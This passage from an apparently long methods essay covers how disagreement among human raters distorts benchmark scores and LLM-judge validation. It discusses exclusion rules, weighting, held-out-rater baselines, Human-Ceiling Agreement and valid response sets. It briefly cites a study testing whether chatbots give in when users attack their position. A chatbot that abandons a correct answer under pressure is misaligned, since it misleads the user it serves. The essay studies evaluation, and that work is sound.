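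They used F1 to compare models with the majority label on the two questions raters agreed on. For the three contested questions, they used the Brier score, which here is the average squared difference between the share of people who said yes and the share of a model's five runs that said yes.

| Model | Political? (F1) | About Saxony? (F1) | Intolerant? (Brier) | Meant to amuse? (Brier) | Thought-provoking? (Brier) |
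|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Higher F1 scores and lower Brier scores are better. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to lead on agreed questions but often trail medium-sized ones on contested questions, and that tests based only on consensus can overstate what models can do. The evidence for this is strongest on intolerance, where the medium-sized model was clearly ahead in both families. On the other two contested questions, the largest Qwen model led its family. The largest Gemma model did not lead even on the agreed questions.

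The change of metric could also explain part of the reversal. A model that gives the same answer in all five runs can have a perfect F1 but must have a poor Brier score where people are divided. Scoring all five questions with both metrics would distinguish between the two explanations. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who kept only the questions above the cut-off would have kept the question about Saxony and dropped the one about intolerance, which is the central question for content moderation.

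### When exclusion is defensible

Evaluators should set the exclusion rule before seeing any system's score. Otherwise they can easily choose a cut-off that favors a particular system, even unintentionally. The rule should state the number of raters and how large a minority counts as a split, and it should depend only on the human ratings. Removing items because the systems disagree about them, or because a favored model got them wrong, would let the choice of items determine the result.

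The evaluator should also know why the panel split, because many causes have a better remedy than exclusion. If a label is wrong or the item doesn't name the country it concerns, the evaluator can fix that and keep the item. Exclusion makes sense when raters can't interpret a comment without a conversation that no longer exists, or when they split over something the test doesn't measure, such as whether a reply in a test of coding skill has too many headings. A split over values is a good reason to remove an item from an arithmetic test, but not from a safety test.

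Finally, the evaluator should report results with and without the excluded items and state how many items the rule removed from each topic. Suppose two systems have these scores on a yes/no test.

| | 850 agreed items | 150 split items | All 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 748 (88%) | 60 (40%) | 808 (80.8%) |
| System B | 731 (86%) | 90 (60%) | 821 (82.1%) |

A leads on the agreed items, but B leads overall. If the split items' labels were coin flips and the systems gave opposite answers on all of them, a gap of 30 or more in either direction would occur only about 2 percent of the time. B therefore probably shares an assumption or preference with most of the raters, and the evaluator can read the split items to find out which. Readers would miss this if they saw only the first column, and would take it for greater skill if they saw only the last.

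Excluded items are worth keeping on file. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman suggest studying hard items to improve the theory behind the task, and returning them to the test once they have a settled answer. For instance, the disputed question from the Thai bar examination could return once the grading rules specify how many marks to deduct for omitting the decisive section of the law.

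## Giving split items less weight, and comparing AI judges with people on them

An evaluator can keep split items in the test and give them less weight instead of deleting them. One simple weight is the margin of the vote, which is the majority's share minus the minority's. Suppose five raters answer yes or no on each of three items, and a system matches the majority on the first two.

| Vote | System matches the majority | Equal weights | Weighted by margin | Unanimous items only |
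|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | Yes | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 to 1 | Yes | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 to 2 | No | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Score | | 67% | 89% | 100% |

One reason to use the margin as the weight is that margin-weighted accuracy ranks systems by how often they agree with a randomly chosen rater. If a share *p* of raters chose the majority answer on an item, a system that gives that answer agrees with a randomly chosen rater with probability *p*, and a system that gives the other answer agrees with probability 1 − *p*. The difference is 2*p* − 1, which is the margin.

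Weighting also reduces the noise from unreliable labels. In the earlier example of 850 clear items and 150 coin flips, the worse of two systems finished first about 18 percent of the time. If five raters label each item and are unanimous on the clear ones, weighting by margin lowers that to about 3 percent.

The weight given to split items can decide which system wins. In the previous section, System A matched 17 more labels than System B on agreed items, and B matched 30 more than A on split items. A therefore wins only if a split item counts for less than 17/30, or about 0.57, of an agreed one. As with an exclusion rule, the evaluator should choose the weights before seeing any scores.

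### Why disputed items flatter LLM judges

To decide whether an LLM judge can replace people, evaluators often compare the agreement coefficient among human raters with the coefficient between the judge and the raters' majority label. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Beyond Correlation* that this comparison makes the judge look better than it is when a dataset has many disputed items.

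When two people disagree on a yes/no item, their agreement with each other is zero, but any third label, even a coin flip, matches one of them, so its average agreement with the two is 50 percent. With more than two options, the third label may match neither person, but then its agreement is zero, the same as theirs. In a simulation, once enough items were uncertain, a random labeler seemed to agree with people about as well as they agreed with one another, or better.

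Real judges show a similar pattern. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for Claude 3 Sonnet on MNLI, an inference dataset with five human labels per item.

| Largest group of human votes | Share of items | Agreement between people | Judge's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 5 of 5 | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 5 | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 3 or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

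Over all items, the judge seems slightly better than a person. It does worse than people on items where they agree and better on items where they don't, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, as in their later study of chest X-rays.

On disputed items, which AI judge does best can depend on which human scores the judges are compared with. For SummEval summaries to which three experts gave three different relevance scores, Mistral Large 2 had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the median score, compared with 0.36 for Claude. When a single expert's scores were used instead, Claude had the higher correlation, at 0.22 compared with 0.19 for Mistral.

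### How sorting by disagreement misleads

Reporting results separately for each level of agreement also has a problem. Suppose three equally good raters, A, B and C, score many replies, each giving a 2, 3 or 4 at random. An evaluator sorts the replies by how far apart A's and B's scores are, then checks how close C's scores are to theirs.

| Replies | Share | Average distance between A and B | Average distance from C to A and B |
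|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| A and B match | 33% | 0 | 0.89 |
| A and B are one point apart | 44% | 1 | 0.83 |
| A and B are two points apart | 22% | 2 | 1 |

C looks worse than A and B on replies where A and B match, and much better on replies where they are two points apart, although nothing distinguishes the three raters. A reply enters the second group only if chance pushed A's and B's ratings in opposite directions, and the evaluator then uses those same two ratings to measure how well people agree. Chance affected C's ratings just as much, but the evaluator didn't use them to pick the replies.

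Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) call this circular analysis, or "double dipping", in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*. In their example, researchers group neurons by their activity before an experiment. The quiet neurons then seem to become more active and the active ones quieter, which can happen in pure noise. The simplest remedy is to form the groups with one set of data and compare them using another.

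The MNLI results need the same caution. The five raters agree perfectly on the unanimous items because the evaluator selected those items for their agreement, and a sixth person would not always agree. Claude matched the majority on 89 percent of these items. The ChaosNLI raters scored about 92 percent on items that nearly everyone in an earlier panel had agreed on. This comparison is rough because the raters and items differ, but Claude's real disadvantage on clear items may have been small.

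*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports that an LLM judge matched the winning score more closely when more of the five human raters agreed on it. The paper concludes that disagreement measures an item's difficulty. But as with ChaosNLI, some of the pattern probably comes from labels that a new panel would reverse.

### Comparing the judge with a held-out person

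*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of LLM judges' apparent advantage remains in a fairer comparison. It reanalyzed three software engineering datasets, using the judge that each original study had found best.

| | Items | Raters per item | Judge | Items with the least agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of code | 1,163 | 3 | GPT-4-turbo | All three scores differ (3–12%) |
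| Commit messages | 400 | 6 | GPT-4 | Scores differ by two points or more (45–50%) |
| Readability of code | 124 | 9 | Mistral Large | Fewer than three of nine raters match the median (7%) |

A commit message is a programmer's note about a change to a program. Raters scored how well each message described what had changed and, separately, how well it explained why. The group with the most agreement consisted of unanimous items, except for readability, where at least five of the nine raters had to match the median. The remaining items formed a middle group.

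The usual comparison is what He and colleagues call the raw gap:

raw gap = α(raters with one another) − α(judge with the panel's median)

A negative gap favors the judge. The comparison is unfair because a median smooths out individual quirks, which makes it easier to match than one person's scores. The matched gap gives people a similar target:

matched gap = α(each rater with the median of the others) − α(judge with the panel's median)

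The calculation holds out each rater in turn. There is still a small mismatch, because it compares the judge with the median of the whole panel but each held-out rater with the median of the other raters.

The fairer baseline removed most of GPT-4's lead on contested explanations of why a change was made. On these 200 messages, GPT-4 agreed with the median human rating at 0.63. People agreed with one another at only 0.40, but a held-out person agreed with the median of the others at 0.57. Using the held-out figure shrank the human-minus-GPT-4 gap from −0.24 to −0.06, which was not statistically significant. For readability over all items, Mistral Large's agreement was 0.28, above the raw human figure of 0.23 but below the held-out figure of 0.40.

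### Two controls for selection

The matched gap still uses the same human ratings to sort the items and to set the baseline. He and colleagues tested for this in two ways.

The panel had six raters, enough to split into two groups of three. One group's scores determined which commit messages counted as contested, and the other group's scores supplied both the label and the human baseline. The split was repeated for all 20 ways of choosing the first group. On contested explanations, GPT-4's average lead was only 0.03.

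Code summaries had only three raters, so the researchers put each rater in the judge's place in turn. They called a summary contested if the other two raters disagreed, then compared the held-out rater with those two. The table shows the matched gaps for content adequacy, or how well a summary covers what the code does.

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, all three raters sort the summaries | −0.43 | −0.43 |
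| Held-out person, the other two raters sort the summaries | −0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries, against the same two raters | −0.26 | −0.30 |

GPT-4-turbo's lead in the first row was significant in both languages, but an ordinary rater in the judge's position had a similar lead, and a larger one than the model's when both judged the same summaries. The model's lead is therefore no evidence that it judges contested summaries better than people do.

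Choosing items by rater agreement also exaggerates the judge's weakness on agreed items, because a person whose own rating helps define "unanimous" automatically scores 1.00 on those items. When only the other five raters' ratings were used to pick the unanimous commit messages, the held-out person's agreement was 0.93 for what had changed and 0.76 for why. GPT-4 was still significantly worse. For readability, Mistral Large's shortfall on the most agreed items fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant.

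Other evaluations would benefit from these controls. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) labels a judge "super-consistent" if it agrees with the human consensus more than people typically agree with one another, and acknowledges that this can be interpreted in two ways. A person whose ratings were left out of the consensus and then compared with it might earn the same label.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether chatbots give in when users attack their position, makes a fairer comparison by measuring its AI judge against individual raters. Kappa was 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between the judge and people. The paper attributes most of the judge's errors to ambiguous labels. But with only 30 items, each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.3. Agreement between the two people was also low enough that a judge with systematic faults could match it.

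*AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether a language model can replace a human rater, with a tolerance that grows as people disagree more. In its simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when agreement between people was above 0.1, but sometimes passed when it was lower. The paper recommends using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

### Newer models as judges

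He et al. repeated the comparison with three models that were at the frontier at the time. The table shows agreement with the panel's median over all items, except in the second column, which shows each held-out person's agreement with the median of the other raters.

| | Held-out person | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
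| Content adequacy, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Fluency, Java | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Fluency, Python | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit message: what | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message: why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
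| Readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Every model scored below the held-out person in every row, and the newer models did not match people more consistently than the older ones. On contested explanations, the three models scored 0.50 to 0.56, above the raw human figure of 0.40 but below the held-out figure of 0.57.

Two systems that combine several AI agents, both running on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, had mixed results. CodeVisionary scored 0.52 on readability, above the held-out person's 0.40, but SE-Jury scored −0.04 on explanations of why a change was made.

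The table is good evidence of which judge best imitates these panels but only weak evidence of which one judges code best, so it doesn't show that newer models understand code less well. The researchers reused prompts that earlier studies had chosen for older models. Alpha also falls when a judge is consistently stricter than the panel, even if the judge ranks the items in the same order. And the readability panel consisted of nine computer science students, so a strong model might disagree with them because it detects something they missed.

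### Human-Ceiling Agreement

For cases where an evaluator needs a single number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which gives split items less weight automatically. For each item, it uses three average distances:

- *C* is the distance between pairs of human ratings.
- *D* is the distance between the judge's rating and the human ratings.
- *R* is the distance to expect between the human ratings and a random scorer, who uses each score as often as people do across the dataset.

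The weight and the final score are

*w* = max(0, *R* − *C*)

HCA = Σ *w*(*R* − *D*) / Σ *w*(*R* − *C*)

A judge scores 0 if it does no better than the random scorer and 1 if it is as close to the raters as they are to one another. Suppose people use all five scores equally often. The first three rows below are the researchers' own example.

| Human ratings | *C* | *R* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
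| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 |
| Tipping reply: four 1s, six 5s | 2.13 | 2.00 | 0 |

If a judge gives a 4 to each of the first two items, its distances are 1 and 0.33, and its HCA is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60. The judge's ratings of the other items don't affect the result. In the real datasets, between 4 and 34 percent of items had a weight of zero, so the method still excludes some items.

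The table shows how the weights changed the influence of each group of commit messages.

| Agreement | What: items | What: weight | Why: items | Why: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most | 8.5% | 46% | 21% | 44% |
| Partial | 46.5% | 46% | 29% | 39% |
| Least | 45% | 8% | 50% | 17% |

Contested explanations made up half of the data but had only 17 percent of the weight. Keeping only unanimous items would have been much more wasteful. For descriptions of what had changed, it would have left only 34 of the 400 messages and made confidence intervals 1.3 to 2 times as wide. Sample size alone would suggest intervals about 3.4 times as wide, but the increase was probably smaller because those 34 messages already had nearly half of the weight.

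No judge was clearly best on HCA either. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on what had changed (0.79), while QwQ-32B, an older open model, scored highest on why (0.91). On the conciseness of Java summaries, all three frontier models scored below zero, which is worse than the random scorer. CodeVisionary scored 1.13 on readability, but a score above 1 only means that a judge is closer to the raters than they are to one another. On that dataset, the raters were also barely closer to one another than to the random scorer, so small differences in distance changed the score a lot.

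The human reference of 1 is also somewhat too high, because the weights favor items on which raters happened to agree. In the example with raters A, B and C, the formula would give weight only to replies on which A and B matched, and C would average 0 although all three are equally good. Larger panels reduce this bias. An evaluator can measure it by calculating HCA for each held-out rater, with weights based only on the other raters, and can then compare the judge with those scores instead of with 1.

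### Partial credit and the ranking of systems

Weights based on votes treat every rater as equally reliable. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each rater's error rates, and gives partial credit for uncertain items. Suppose the model assigns a reply a probability of 0.5 of being correct, 0.3 of being partly correct and 0.2 of being wrong. If a partly correct reply is worth half a point, this one earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 points. Using only the most probable label would give it the full point.

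They compared partial credit with majority voting and with the most probable Dawid–Skene label on four datasets. Rank variation in the table is the average standard deviation of a system's rank when they used only some of the raters.

| Dataset | Systems | Unanimous items | Systems that changed rank | Rank variation: majority vote | Rank variation: most probable label | Rank variation: partial credit |
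|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies (MT-Bench) | 6 | 17% | 0 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Abusive conversations (ConvAbuse) | 2 | 78% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| News summaries (QAGS) | 2 | 66% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical summaries (MSLR) | 6 | 69% | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Replacing majority voting with partial credit changed the ranking only on the medical summaries, where partial credit was also the least stable method. That dataset has just 39 summaries and two raters, and each system's score depends on four to eight summaries, so the changes could easily be due to chance. Two of the other datasets have only two systems to rank.

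MT-Bench is the best evidence for the method, but the gain in stability is small. Its raters compared pairs of replies, and Bonagiri and colleagues converted each win, tie or loss into a score for the reply. A reply can beat a weak reply and lose to a strong one, so some of the apparent disagreement between raters may come from differences in what the reply was compared with.

Partial credit also has little effect on most split items. Raters disagreed on 83 percent of the MT-Bench replies, but the model gave its label a probability below 70 percent on only 8 percent. The model quickly assigns a high probability to one label, as it did on the tipping reply, because it assumes that raters err independently. In the simulations that varied the number of ratings per item, partial credit and the most probable label were equally stable, and both were slightly more stable than majority voting, so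 most of the benefit seems to come from modeling the raters' errors rather than from giving partial credit.

### Weights in training

Developers can also weight training data by rater agreement. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with a version of DPO. They estimated each rater's reliability, used it to choose the better reply in each pair, and gave more weight to pairs with more agreement. The weight starts as 1 − entropy, and a second formula narrows its range. If all raters are equally reliable, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a pair split three to one gets 0.59.

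The table shows how much each part contributed when Llama 3 8B was trained on MultiPref. The scores are win rates against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test built from difficult user requests.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 43.7% |
| Agreement weights only | 42.5% |
| Reliability-based labels only | 45.4% |
| Both | 46.6% |

Agreement weights didn't help on their own, and added about a point when combined with the new labels. Using 1 − entropy as the weight without compressing it lowered the win rate on a second chatbot test from 37.5 percent with the new labels alone to 35.5 percent, the same as ordinary DPO. Those weights are also smaller overall, so the model may have learned less from each example.

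Some of the gain attributed to the new labels may come from excluding tied pairs. The reliability model classified 29 percent of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12 percent under a simple vote, and Huang and colleagues removed all ties before training.

### Whether low weight hides contested topics

Giving split items less weight keeps them in a test, but the test can still measure little about the subjects that divide people. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), raters labeled TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. Two raters agreed 56 to 69 percent of the time on topics such as border control, refugees and Islam, and 91 to 95 percent of the time on the clearest topics. Some of the contested topics had only 10 to 20 comments, so their figures are rough.

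Suppose pairs of raters agree 60 percent of the time on half of a test's yes/no items and 93 percent of the time on the other half. An evaluator might weight items linearly, from 0 at 50 percent agreement, the rate expected from coin flips, to 1 at 100 percent. The contested items would get a weight of 0.2 and the clear ones 0.86, so the contested half of the test would determine 19 percent of the score.

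*Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (2025) reports similar clustering. Negative traits were almost three times as common among the fifth of items with the highest variance as among the rest. A stereotype test that gives split items less weight would therefore give the least weight to many of the most harmful stereotypes.

Weights can also suppress a minority's views within a topic. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to train reward models on the preferences of particular groups. A preference gets less weight if a general reward model scores the rejected reply higher than the chosen one. This is meant to limit the influence of outliers, but a group's most distinctive preferences are also the most likely to conflict with a general model, and the weighting can't distinguish them from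 careless ratings.

The objection is therefore largely right about a single weighted score. Low weight has the advantage over exclusion that the items remain available for separate analysis. An evaluator can fix each topic's share of the total before weighting the items within it. In the example above, contested topics would then keep half of the score, while the clearest items within each topic would still count most.

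That doesn't protect minorities within a topic. In *AltRA-Test*'s simulations, a model that followed the smaller of two groups rarely passed when the larger group dominated the panel. The paper recommends separate variants of its test when the model should represent each group. He and colleagues advise evaluators to report contested items separately and keep human reviewers for them, even when an LLM judge is reliable enough to rate the rest.

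## Accepting more than one answer

Giving the tipping reply less weight doesn't change its gold label, so an LLM judge that assumes the setting is Japan and gives the reply a 1 still loses credit, though less. A third treatment counts more than one rating as correct, so a judge can get full credit for a 5 or a 1. Guerdan and colleagues proposed it in 2024, partly because evaluators can't remove every ambiguous item from a safety test when many people regard the whole task as subjective.

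### The true score and the gold-label score

An item's valid response set contains every rating that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. For the Cheesehead sentence, it is {yes, no}. Let *Ŷ* be a model's rating of a randomly chosen item, *G* the item's gold label and *V* its valid response set. Guerdan and colleagues compare two scores:

gold-label score = P(*Ŷ* = *G*)

true score = P(*Ŷ* ∈ *V*)

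The true score exceeds the gold-label score by

P(*Ŷ* is valid but differs from *G*) − P(*Ŷ* equals *G* but *G* is not valid)

If every gold label is valid, the second term is zero and the gold-label score can't be too high. It is too low whenever the model gives a valid answer that the raters' majority did not choose. In an experiment with randomly generated data, Guerdan and colleagues found that the gold-label score fell further below the true score as the share of indeterminate items grew, since each of those items has more than one valid answer.

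The second term matters when raters are mistaken. An LLM judge that approves the leap-year reply agrees with seven of the ten raters but is still wrong. A test with many wrong labels like this can overstate a model's performance, so gold labels understate it only if the evaluator has dealt with errors first.

### Bounds on the true score

Finding the valid response set of every item is expensive. Guerdan and colleagues suggest calculating a range for the true score from partial knowledge. They describe two ways to do this but give no formulas.

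Suppose 30 of a test's 100 items are indeterminate. A model matches the gold label on 56 of the 70 determinate items and 15 of the 30 indeterminate ones, so its gold-label score is 71 percent.

| What the evaluator knows | Lowest true score | Highest true score |
|---|---|---|
| Which 30 items are indeterminate (partition bound) | 71% | 86% |
| Only that 30 items are indeterminate (prevalence bound) | 71% | 100% |

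The model differs from the gold label on 29 items. With the partition bound, the evaluator knows that 14 of these are determinate, so the model is wrong on them. It may have given another valid answer on each of the other 15, so its score could be as high as 71 + 15 = 86. With the prevalence bound, the evaluator can't rule out that all 29 are among the 30 indeterminate items, so the model may have made no mistakes.

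The prevalence bound is more useful when fewer items are indeterminate. If the test had only 10 indeterminate items, the highest possible score would be 81 percent. Guerdan and colleagues suggest estimating how many there are by checking a random sample. If 30 of 100 items sampled from a large test are indeterminate, the estimated share has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the upper bound can be off by the same amount.

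Both ranges assume that every gold label is valid and that, on determinate items, it is the only correct answer. The 2024 framework lists rater error among the influences on a label, but its description of the bounds doesn't include a way to adjust for an invalid label. If 4 determinate items had wrong gold labels and the model matched all 4, the model's true score could be as low as 67 percent.

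On yes/no items, the partition bound should give a single number. Both answers to an indeterminate yes/no item are valid, so the model is right on all 30 and its true score is exactly 86 percent. A range makes sense if the items have three or more options, or if some of the 30 are only suspected of being indeterminate. The paper's notation allows the second case, since it describes the indeterminate group as items with one or more valid responses, though "one or more" may be a mistake for "more than one".

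Some items will end up in the wrong group. Guerdan and colleagues propose sorting items by how much raters or language models agree, and treating those with agreement below a cut-off as indeterminate. This method would count the leap-year reply as indeterminate because its raters split, and miss the reply "about 12 percent" if raters with different countries in mind all gave it a 3. The first mistake can make the upper bound too high, and the second can make it too low.

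### What a forced choice hides

A rater who considers two options reasonable can report only one of them, so accepting every option that many raters chose may not correctly identify the set of valid responses. For example, two very different groups of people could produce a split of 52 percent yes and 48 percent no on the same item.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only yes | 52% | 40% |
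| Accept only no | 48% | 0% |
| Accept both | 0% | 60% |
| Forced to choose: yes | 52% | 52% |
| Forced to choose: no | 48% | 48% |
| Find yes acceptable | 52% | 100% |
| Find no acceptable | 48% | 60% |

In Group 2, 40 percent of people accept only yes and 60 percent accept both answers. Those who accept both pick no four times in five, so the share of yes votes is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.52. Nobody in Group 2 would object to a yes, while almost half of Group 1 would. Adding raters makes the estimate of the 52 percent more precise, but the evaluator still can't tell which group the raters come from.

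Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, put this into a model that separates what raters find acceptable from how they choose. It starts from θ, the share of raters who would accept each possible set of answers if nobody made mistakes. A matrix *E* describes how errors change those sets, for example when a rater overlooks a second meaning. A matrix *F* gives the probability that someone with a particular set picks each option when forced to choose. The forced-choice votes are then

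*O* = *F* *E* θ

A table Λ records which options belong to which sets. The share of raters whose set includes each option is

Ω = Λ *E* θ

Without errors, Group 2 has *O* = (0.52, 0.48) and Ω = (1.00, 0.60). The numbers in Ω can add up to more than 1 because one rater can accept several options. An ordinary rating study measures only *O*. Many combinations would fit a 52 percent yes vote, even if the evaluator knew that people who accept both answers choose by flipping a fair coin. For example, 52 percent could accept only yes and 48 percent only no, or 4 percent could accept only yes and 96 percent both.

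Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the distribution of response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning it tells raters what to do when several answers seem right. For a yes/no question, they suggest adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. "Maybe" must have only that meaning, so the Arabic study's middle score, which meant "neutral or context-dependent", would not work.

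This works less well on a scale. A yes/no question has three possible sets of acceptable answers, but a five-point scale has 2⁵ − 1 = 31, too many to list as options. The alternative is to ask raters to select every option that could reasonably apply. According to Guerdan's documentation for the paper's code, this may be slower than forced choice when there are many options, but easier on simple questions, because raters no longer have to decide between two answers they accept.

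Letting raters select several options doesn't solve the tipping problem by itself. Raters who assume the United States without noticing will select only 5, and those who assume Japan in the same way will select only 1. Their response sets would look like Group 1's, although most of them might accept the other rating if someone pointed out that the question doesn't name a country. A better instruction would be "Select every rating that would be right for some user who might ask this question."

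### Choosing an LLM judge

Forced choice can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong LLM judge. In the published version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice measures performed up to 31 percent worse than judges chosen with response sets. In one example from the code documentation, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge, but the standard method ranked it fourth.

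In an earlier version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models as judges of toxicity in online comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small came seventh. When they compared the models with response sets instead, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude's decisions were 30 percent less consistent with people's.

The comparison measured how well each judge would work as a content filter that removes a comment if the share of response sets that include "toxic" reaches a threshold τ. The researchers ran each model ten times per comment to estimate its response sets, applied the threshold to the model's response sets and to people's, and counted how often the two decisions matched. They also tested the judges on estimating what share of a system's outputs have some property.

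A fixed threshold lets the person who runs the filter decide what to do with ambiguous comments. If 35 percent of raters include "toxic" in their sets, a cautious forum with τ = 0.3 removes the comment, and a more permissive one with τ = 0.5 keeps it. Under forced choice, each rater would settle such cases in their own way.

However, nobody collected response sets from people for this experiment. The existing datasets had only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed a value for β, the probability that a rater who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". In the earlier example, if yes means toxic, β is 0 for Group 1 and 1 for Group 2. If a share *p* of raters chose "toxic", the share whose response sets include it is

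*p* + β(1 − *p*)

The researchers tried a range of values for β but always assumed it was the same for every item in a task, an assumption that is hard to believe. With β = 0.3, 30 percent of raters would accept "toxic" even for a friendly comment that none of them had called toxic, so a filter with τ = 0.3 would remove every comment. With τ = 0.5, it would remove any comment that at least 29 percent of raters had called toxic. To some extent, then, the experiment shows that the judge closest to the majority's view is not the best one for a filter with a lower threshold. That is useful, but the 30 and 31 percent figures depend on assumptions about people that nobody has checked.

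The researchers have firmer evidence that models differ in how they choose when several answers seem right, because they observed both the models' forced choices and their response sets. When models rated the fluency of summaries, their β values ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. Two judges that accept the same answers can therefore make different forced choices, and one may appear to agree better with people.

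An AI judge's forced choices can mislead even if people's don't. With β set to 0 for people on the fluency task, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo as the best judge, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

How much response sets help an evaluator depends on β. Selecting judges with measures that use a single gold label, such as kappa, gave poor judges even when β was small. The best forced-choice measure, which compared the full distribution of human votes with the judge's, did nearly as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. An evaluator therefore needs at least a rough idea of how often raters would accept a second answer.

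For an existing dataset, Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters for both a forced choice and a response set on a small part of it. In their simulations, about 100 of these paired ratings were enough to choose judges almost as good as those chosen with full knowledge. This was easy because each simulated task had a single β. If 60 of 100 raters choose "not toxic" and 18 of those 60 would also accept "toxic", β is 0.3, with a margin of error of about 0.12. Estimating β separately for many kinds of comment would take far more than 100 ratings. If new ratings are impossible, the evaluator can rank the judges under several values of β and check whether the top-ranked judge changes.

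### How many raters make an answer reasonable

The 2024 definition accepts an answer that is correct under any reasonable interpretation but does not define "reasonable". The simplest rule is to accept every answer that at least one rater gave. This rule also accepts careless mistakes, which become more likely as the panel grows. Suppose a yes/no item has one correct answer and each rater gets it wrong 8 percent of the time, about the error rate of the ChaosNLI raters on their hidden checks. The table shows how often the valid response set would include the wrong answer.

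| Rule for accepting an answer | 5 raters | 10 raters | 50 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one rater chose it | 34% | 57% | 98% |
| At least 20 percent of raters chose it | 34% | 19% | 0.6% |

A 20 percent threshold works well against slips in a panel of 50, but it also removes valid answers that few raters think of. If 15 percent of potential raters imagine Japan when reading the tipping question, the threshold will exclude their answer about 79 percent of the time. The threshold would also accept the incorrect rating of the leap-year reply.

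According to the code documentation, noisy response sets can still rank judges correctly, because the same human errors affect the comparison with every judge. This helps in choosing a judge, as long as the errors don't resemble one judge's own mistakes, but it doesn't help an evaluator determine whether a particular answer is valid.

Counting votes is an indirect way to decide whether a rating belongs in the set of accepted answers, because a rating's validity depends on the interpretation behind it, not on how many raters thought of it. The re-rating test is more direct. In that test, most raters gave the tipping reply a 5 for Chicago and a 1 for Tokyo, which is good evidence that both ratings belong in the set. The evidence would be equally good if only one rater in the original panel had thought of Japan.

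The same example shows that a gold label can fall outside the valid response set. The panel that wasn't shown a country gave the reply a mean score of 3.40, which rounds to 3, but nobody gave it a 3 in either the Chicago or the Tokyo version. A judge that gives it a 3 would match the rounded mean but be wrong for both users.

The evaluator still has to decide which conditions to test. A country with 5 percent of users is probably worth testing, but not an interpretation that no real user is likely to have in mind. For a question about a dangerous medicine, even a condition that applies to few users might matter.

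### When almost any answer is correct

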